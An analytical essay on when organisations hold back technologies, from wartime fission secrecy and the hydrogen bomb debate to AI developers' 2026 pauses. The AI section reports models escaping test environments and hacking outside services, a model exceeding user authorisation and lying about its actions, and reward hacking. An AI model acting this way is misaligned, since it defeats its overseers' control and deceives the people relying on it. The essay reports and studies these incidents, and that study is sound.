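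Joliot rejected the plan in April. He believed in open science, but he also feared that rivals would publish first and that he would then struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. He knew the plan only as the idea of two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Like a hunter in a stag hunt who expects the others to leave, he doubted that everyone would keep to it. His team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed.

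The physicists did better in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. Szilard withheld his paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded Herbert Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though he did not realise that it did. In June two Berkeley physicists who had missed the connection with fission published the first step of that route, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit, who chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee was censoring all American fission research without a government order.

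Szilard saw that withholding papers would hurt younger physicists most. He told a government committee that a physicist who had not yet made a name should receive some compensation for not publishing, perhaps an addition to his salary. The committee did almost nothing. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with their original dates, and Turner's came out in 1946.

At least one of these secrets may have mattered. Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide this, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to, and he did. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the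 course of the war. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

The physicists stopped publishing but still pursued the bomb. While Szilard was arguing for secrecy, he and Albert Einstein were also urging the American government to support fission research. Keeping results from Germany helped the physicists' own side in a war, and several of them had fled Hitler or his allies. Secrecy could also give them an advantage over other researchers. Szilard argued that if Columbia stopped publishing, Joliot would have to stop too, because otherwise the Americans would know his results and he would not know theirs.

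### Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949

In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies wanted the United States to respond by building the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, as fast as possible. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Robert Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the committee's nine members, including Enrico Fermi, attended the meeting.

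The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years, but advised against making one. Six members wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", because using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. All the members opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about whether an American pledge should depend on the Soviet reply.

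According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer later conceded under a lawyer's questioning that the six members' statement had opposed the programme itself, though people often describe it as advice against a crash programme only. But he also said that the members had told the commission their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

The committee gave prudent reasons as well as moral ones for not building the Super. It thought that the United States did not need the weapon because it could already retaliate with atomic bombs, that the Super might cost more per square mile destroyed, and that owning it would turn world opinion against the country. The same report recommended work on tactical atomic weapons and studies of how to produce more bomb material. The physicist Herbert York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Super was the only type of nuclear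 weapon the committee opposed.

The five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission disagreed about whether to build the hydrogen bomb. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), they told President Truman that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States. Three recommended against building it. One of the three, Henry Smyth, added that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The two remaining commissioners, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

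Truman ordered the work to continue on 31 January 1950, three months after the committee met. The first American test, in November 1952, released about a thousand times as much energy as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion fuel in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design both, had started work in 1948, and he later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His testimony is good evidence that an American example would not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it does not show that the advice was bad, because the committee had already considered a Soviet hydrogen bomb and thought atomic bombs would be a sufficient reply.

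The United States therefore gave up nothing, but the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned him that the bacteria might escape from the laboratory, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, joining DNA from different species had become so much easier that Berg's caution alone could do little to prevent such experiments.

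In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, acting as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later said that scientists everywhere had observed the pause.

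The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, but still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

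The biologists lost some months in a fast-moving field. They also had selfish reasons to wait. Laboratory workers would have been the first to fall ill, many biologists expected Congress to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them about lawsuits. The pause also did not take away the commercial rewards. In November 1974, while it was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, and the patent eventually earned more than 200 million dollars. The pause held among scientists who published their work, but it did not bind the Soviet Union, which was then building up a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

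### Facial recognition, 2020

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd. Within three weeks IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had each announced limits on facial recognition software. Researchers had been reporting since 2018 that such software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people.

| | Announcement in June 2020 | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | It would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition | By 2023 it had a British government contract for a system that included facial recognition |
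| Amazon | Police could not use its facial recognition for a year | It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | It would not sell to US police departments until there was a national law | In 2024 it barred US police from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition |

None of the three companies seems to have given up much revenue. Facial recognition was a small business for IBM. One of Amazon's best-known police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, was paying about $7 a month. Microsoft said it had no police departments as customers. The companies may have given up larger future sales, but nobody outside them knows how large they expected those sales to be.

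The announcements also had obvious advantages for the companies. They came during mass protests against the police, and Amazon and Microsoft both asked for legislation, which would have bound their competitors as well. American police could still buy facial recognition from smaller companies such as Clearview AI.

In 2023, when *The Verge* reported IBM's British contract, worth about 55 million pounds, IBM replied that the system was not general purpose. The wording of its promise allows this reading, but many people who praised IBM in 2020 would not have expected it. The executive who made the promise still ran the company, so a change of leadership does not explain the contract. Amazon's decision to extend its ban is better evidence of principle, because Congress had passed no law and public attention had faded. In 2024 an official inventory listed an FBI project that used the same Amazon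 software, but Amazon said that nothing in the inventory indicated use for facial recognition.

### How typical are these cases?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has tried to find out how often people abandon technologies they could have pursued. His longlist has about 160 candidate cases, though he warns that many need much more investigation. His Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) gives examples ranging from radiological "death dust" to a Soviet internet. He also reports that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

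The nuclear figure is especially useful because it includes the programmes that went ahead and so gives a rate, but it does not show why the others stopped. Several states did so under American pressure or because an ally offered to protect them. Maas recognises this difficulty in his wider collection of cases. Some projects ended because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, others because of infighting or diplomatic bargaining. He finds that moral concerns, fear of the risks, treaties or public pressure seem to have been decisive in only a few. Delay can also result from a mistake rather than restraint, as when English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

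Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people overestimate the economic forces behind technology, because the world pursues hardly any of the technologies it could. Her examples of valuable technologies slowed by concern about safety or ethics include human cloning, nuclear energy and the experiments that Berg's committee paused. She also cites penicillin, which was neglected for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year. The delay shows that people don't always pursue a technology with large potential benefits, but it is not evidence of conscience, since nobody was holding penicillin back.

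Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, uses a definition closer to corporate generosity. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for actors who might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists many candidates but only three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

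These three cases involve a great deal of money. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates the potential benefits of geoengineering at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year, for a cost of 1 to 10 billion. But it is unclear who could have collected those benefits, and AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason for doubt. A vaccine maker that sped up its trials would have saved many lives without necessarily selling many more doses. Regulators, ethics boards and public opposition were also responsible for much of the restraint. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might have destroyed itself, so we can learn little about its morals from its compliance. Regulators also have selfish reasons for caution, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good.

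AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related work. This is a sensible way to discover what is possible, but it cannot show how often restraint happens, because nobody collected decisions to go ahead in the same way. The historical record is also skewed towards weapons that were built, since these leave factories, victims and archives, while a dropped proposal may leave only a memo.

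Gaps in the historical record can make organisations look less restrained and more interested in publicity than they were. Suppose that organisations considered 1,000 profitable but dangerous technologies, went ahead with 800 and gave up 200 out of concern for outsiders. They announced 20 of the decisions to give up a technology and made the other 180 quietly. Historians learn of 760 of the projects that went ahead, all 20 of the announced decisions and only 18 of the quiet ones. In the cases they know about, organisations showed restraint 38 times out of 798, or about 5 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. More than half of the restraint they know about was publicly announced, although the true share is a tenth.

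In *No True Scotland*, part of a newer series on the history of technology, Maas gives a physical example of lost evidence. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers more than 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar. Lightning eventually burned them down completely, while many smaller stone monuments elsewhere still stand. He also objects to dismissing every society that took an unusual technical path as not really technological. Doing so makes the theory that technology follows one route impossible to disprove, like the theory that every generous company must secretly expect a reward.

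Abandoned projects are also easy to misread because, as Maas notes, observers often assume that the technology would never have worked and that its would-be makers knew this. The hydrogen bomb design under discussion in 1949, for example, turned out to be unworkable, and the American programme succeeded only after Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a different one in 1951. If Truman had taken the committee's advice, a later historian might have wrongly concluded that the United States could not have built the bomb it gave up.

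People who want to find restraint can make the opposite mistake and see it where something else explains the outcome. Maas attributes the early electric car's decline to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the weak batteries of the time may explain as much. The four cases in this section were also chosen because they are famous and well documented, and three of them concern scientists, who write letters and keep archives. The cases can show that certain kinds of restraint occur, but their number cannot be used to estimate how common restraint is.

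### Organisations and their members

The physicists' first attempt at secrecy failed partly because they had no organisation. Any laboratory could ruin the plan, and Joliot could not tell whether Szilard spoke for anybody else. Breit's committee then gave them a procedure for deciding what to publish, and the journal editors enforced its decisions. Physicists who disliked secrecy complied with it, as Fermi had already done when Pegram asked him to. The group held back more reliably than its members would have separately, although Niebuhr thought that groups were more selfish than the people in them.

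The hydrogen bomb fits Niebuhr's view better. All the advisers who attended and three of the five commissioners opposed building it, but the president had the final say and the state built it. Fermi, who had called the weapon evil, helped with calculations for it at Los Alamos the following summer. An organisation can ignore the scruples of many of its members if they can advise but not decide. The advisory committee recommended restraint and the biologists at Asilomar agreed on it, but both groups needed somebody else to turn their judgement into a lasting rule.

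Anderson, who held back his thesis, and Oppenheimer, who lost his clearance, made the clearest personal sacrifices. The companies gave up little that anyone can measure. But Amazon's ban suggests that a company's restraint can go beyond what its owners ask for. In 2019 only about 2 per cent of its shareholders' votes supported a proposal to stop selling the software to governments unless the board was satisfied that it would not harm civil rights. Amazon banned the police from using it a year later, when the protests had given the company a new reason to worry about its reputation.

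## What AI developers have held back, 2019 to 2026

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited a product that earned them very little. Leading AI developers have since delayed or restricted models at the centre of their business, so they may have had more to lose. It is usually easy to establish what they did, but much harder to know why. Companies' stated reasons are documented, though they may not be sincere, and outsiders can only infer other reasons from a company's circumstances.

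### Two early delays

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no products, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text in fluent English. It published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, because people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Before the full release, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, which took about 50,000 dollars' worth of computing to make.

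OpenAI had no sales to lose by delaying GPT-2, and critics suspected that it wanted attention, which it got when newspapers reported that it had built a program too dangerous to release. The delay also set a precedent that suited OpenAI's business in 2020, when it sold access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and kept the model itself private. OpenAI may already have had this in mind in 2019, but that is a guess.

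Anthropic's first delay of a release drew no attention at the time. In March 2023 the company said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and quickly gained tens of millions of users. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the grounds that the model was by then less far ahead of what the public could already use.

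A wish for a good reputation does not easily explain the delay, because the public heard about it only afterwards, though Anthropic has since benefited from the story. A more plausible selfish explanation is that Anthropic, then about a year old, lacked the staff and computing power to serve millions of people. It may also not have known what it was giving up, since even OpenAI was surprised by the demand for ChatGPT. The delay may have lost Anthropic the chance to lead a huge market. But the loss it expected in 2022 was probably far smaller, and the expected loss is the one that counts, as with Coop's campaign.

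### Limits on who may use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

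Four months is a long time in this industry, and Amodei's claim is more specific than most. But he made it months later, while defending his company's record. Outsiders can also infer commercial reasons for the limits. A large model is expensive to run, so restricting access saves computing power, and it can also make the product seem more impressive. The limits did not rule out every offensive use. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed engineers with the US National Security Agency to deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

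OpenAI faced a similar decision in August over GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. Anthropic had delayed the release of Mythos for such reasons, but not its development.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had done so. In tests run by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. OpenAI therefore reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with other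 security specialists to follow.

The wider release began in early September, about four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. OpenAI used the time partly to train Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra itself refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned customers that the new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so it accepted some commercial cost, although it did not estimate how much.

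OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best kept to what people wanted of it. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different kind of simulation. The two results are compatible because the tests differed, but they mean that OpenAI's own tests are not enough to show that the delay made Astra safe.

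### Pauses in training

The limits on Mythos and Astra affected customers, but in 2026 both companies also interrupted their own training after models attacked real computers. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and rewards its successes, but it can also reward cheating. OpenAI said it needed time to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that preliminary evidence of Astra's abilities also contributed to the decision. OpenAI kept its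 largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good sign in remarks quoted by Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She thought a developer should give itself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set a fixed delay. Axios also listed several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI. Their departures left fewer people inside the company to argue for a longer pause, though they do not show that the pause was insincere.

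Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems, in three incidents that the company disclosed in July. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, but someone had left an internet connection open by mistake and the models found it. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had responded by pausing outside parties' cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training but kept some environments out of use.

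The same document described an earlier, less visible pause. In April, before any of the incidents came to light, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than a tenth of those in use. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please an imaginary reviewer.

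Anthropic gave safety as its reason, and it has some evidence that the danger was real. Its researchers trained a model on 80 environments whose flaws let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems more than the ordinary models did. But these measures also served the business. Customers do not want a model that pretends to have finished its work, and an unprotected model, Anthropic's most valuable property, could be stolen. Publicity is a weaker explanation of the April freeze, since Anthropic waited four months to describe it.

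*Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that neither company stopped altogether. Anthropic released a new version of its Fable model on 1 September, and Astra followed within days. The essay doesn't treat this as hypocrisy, because Fable had probably finished training well before the pause. It argues that the cyber tests were a minor loss to Anthropic and that the halt to higher-risk training was plausibly a much larger one.

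OpenAI's next pause was broader and followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training that should have had no internet access exploited a weakness in the network and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they did not end the training run for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had better safeguards. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

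The pause did not cover products that were ready for sale. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same week it reported the incident. OpenAI gave up progress towards future models but kept earning money from finished ones.

### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave false accounts of what it had done. Jain said that making it less likely to give up on difficult tasks had also made it more likely to continue without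 permission.

This reason is well documented, but a company with no concern for outsiders could have had it too. Businesses pay for a model that works alone, and they would soon stop if it misused their accounts and lied about it. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier, so it had a new flagship to sell. The decision may have been ordinary quality control. Concern for the public would be a better explanation if OpenAI had expected customers to buy the model anyway, but it has not published the sales forecast that would settle this.

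### Six weeks before the next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from vast amounts of text, so customers would not notice the delay for months. He said the delay was meant to protect the finished model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

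*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic would be burning a lead rather than dropping out.

The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic now works. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had seen the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six full weeks in a year would still advance almost 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic lost less than that because it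 postponed only one stage of its work.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay, because the company set both the original date and the new one. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint, but it also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. That disclosure is the best reason to believe the company, and stronger evidence than an essay by its chief executive, because a company can be sued over a false statement in its prospectus.

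Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at around 1.3 trillion dollars, so the rise was worth roughly 200 billion. The delay did not necessarily cause this rise. Investors could have read about the delay five weeks earlier, and on the day of the announcement the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes, which forced many funds to buy them. Anthropic had also decided on the delay before its shares were on the market, when it could not have known how investors would respond.

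Scripps News also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Yet the company had updated both Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Like OpenAI in September, Anthropic kept earning money from existing products while it held back later ones.

### The acts compared

The explanations in the sixth column are inferences, and several could be wrong.

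| Act | What the developer gave up | How long | Known cost | Did a law, order or policy require it? | Possible self-interest | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publishing the full model | Nearly 9 months | No sales to lose | No | Publicity | OpenAI |
| First Claude, 2022 | Public release | Up to a year | Perhaps an early lead in chatbots | No | Too small to serve many users | Anthropic |
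| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | About 4 months | Part of a lead, says Amodei | No | Saving computing power | Anthropic |
| Higher-risk training, summer 2026 | Some training and cyber tests | Several weeks | No figure | No | Preventing more break-ins | Anthropic |
| August pause, 2026 | Training of the latest models | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | No figure | Own safety standards | Preventing another scandal | OpenAI |
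| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Earlier release and open access to cyber features | About 4 weeks; limits on access continued | No figure | Own policy | Avoiding blame for attacks | OpenAI |
| September pause, 2026 | Most work on its strongest models | Open-ended when announced | A "competitive cost" | No | Keeping control of its systems | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | October release | Shelved | No figure | Own release standard | Customers would distrust it | OpenAI |
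| Next Claude model, 2026 | Start of pretraining | At least 6 weeks | No figure | Own new standard | Protecting the model from theft | Anthropic |

The last column lists only companies because neither has said much about who inside it made these decisions. Jain explained why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, but she did not say whether she could have stopped the release on her own. It would help to know whether a committee applied a written rule or a chief executive decided and others agreed. On List and Pettit's account, the first looks more like a decision of the company itself.

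The developers chose delays that left their current income mostly intact. In 2026 neither company withdrew a profitable model, and most of the interruptions lasted weeks. A realist would predict this, since restraint should shrink as it becomes more expensive. But a conscientious company might do the same if the danger lay mainly in the next model rather than in those already on sale.

Some restraint is probably missing from this record too. Anthropic's first delay and its April freeze became public only when the company chose to mention them. Developers may also stay silent about abandoning a dangerous line of research because announcing it would alert rivals to that research.

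### Orders and laws

When a company holds something back because a government ordered it to, that is not evidence of generosity. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. In 2026, as Hahn mentions, the US government cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. A very large number of people may have lost access, but the government made that decision.

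The government probably did not directly order the delay of Astra, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. But a company may volunteer in the hope of avoiding an order.

The distinction between law and company policy has become less sharp. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. OpenAI may therefore not have been legally free to ignore its own safeguards once Astra had reached the Critical level. But a million dollars is very little to OpenAI, and the law lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and justifies it within 30 days.

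### Pledges withdrawn

Developers have also taken back promises of restraint. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to 10 billion dollars, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the necessary certifications, so it might not have won the full contract anyway.

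In February 2025 Google removed the list, which had been in place for more than six and a half years. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They promised that Google would continue to respect international law and human rights. Google seems to have had a commercial reason too, because rivals were selling AI to armed forces and the list limited its ability to do the same.

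From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. This commitment was central to the company's reputation, but Axios reports that Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become more dangerous, which is the problem with dropping out in Carlsmith's example. The argument also suited Anthropic's financial interests, because it was preparing to sell shares.

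The old policy was less firm than many people believed. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The new policy provides for a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company accepts that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it but says the goals are "no hard commitments". OpenAI had already announced in April 2025 that it, too, might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

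Within ten months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic had frozen its training environments, interrupted higher-risk training and postponed its next model. A cynic can answer that the company no longer had to stop for as long as safety required and could choose pauses it could tolerate. Even so, it showed more restraint than its written policy in March alone would have led an observer to expect.

### Promises to the White House

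In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Nine more joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model. They did not require any company to give up a capability, so they are a test of whether companies keep safety promises in general.

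In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to what each company had made public. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero there.

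The scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights well but not explain how, since a full description would help thieves, or it might publish a good policy that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they keep their commitments in a form that others can verify. Anthropic's later conduct suggests that the low scores for security reflected more than a lack of disclosure. In 2026 it twice moved staff to security work, and more than three years after the promise it still wanted extra time to protect its next model's weights.

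### Calls to slow down together

A developer that calls on all its rivals to slow down gives up nothing until they agree. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors without human help. As Fudan University explains, the report proposed a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and others could verify that they had. Many people took it as an unconditional call for a worldwide pause. Anthropic said that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, because its competitors would overtake it.

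Hahn notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering days earlier. The timing can support opposite conclusions. A company that wants a high price for its shares has reason not to suggest that its industry should stop. But a warning that its products may soon improve themselves also advertises their power, and a verified pause would protect the companies already in front. Hahn's stronger objection is that Anthropic did not say what researchers would have to achieve before the pause could end.

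During the summer, employees of leading laboratories signed a letter on "pacing the frontier". Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes it as asking people to prepare for a possible slowdown. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its staff had signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in remarks that Sloan (2026) quoted on 6 September in *Pacing consensus*. Pachocki did not believe any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards.

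Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same.

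The agreement had little immediate effect on sales. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to slowing down. It also reports that OpenAI had decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. If safety was the reason, OpenAI gave up a chance to raise a lot of money, but companies postpone share offerings for many reasons.

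Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards at each stage. OpenAI also asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose to those that hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's position that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that legislation should slow it. He claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is sometimes true and sometimes not, and that at other times circumstances left the company no choice.

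Amodei would like the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait voluntarily. During that time its staff may still use the new model for safety, security and alignment research, and Anthropic decides which work counts. A longer wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if rivals did not also wait, which is a reason to ask for a law. Independent evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and may be able to tell whether it keeps to the 14 days.

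## Is holding back a developer's duty or more than its duty?

A developer's motives do not determine whether it had a duty to hold back. A company that delays a dangerous model only to protect its reputation may still be doing what it owes the public, and sincere concern may lead a company to a delay that does more harm than good. Even someone who thinks companies never act from conscience can therefore ask which delays are required, optional or mistaken.

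### The reckless taxi driver

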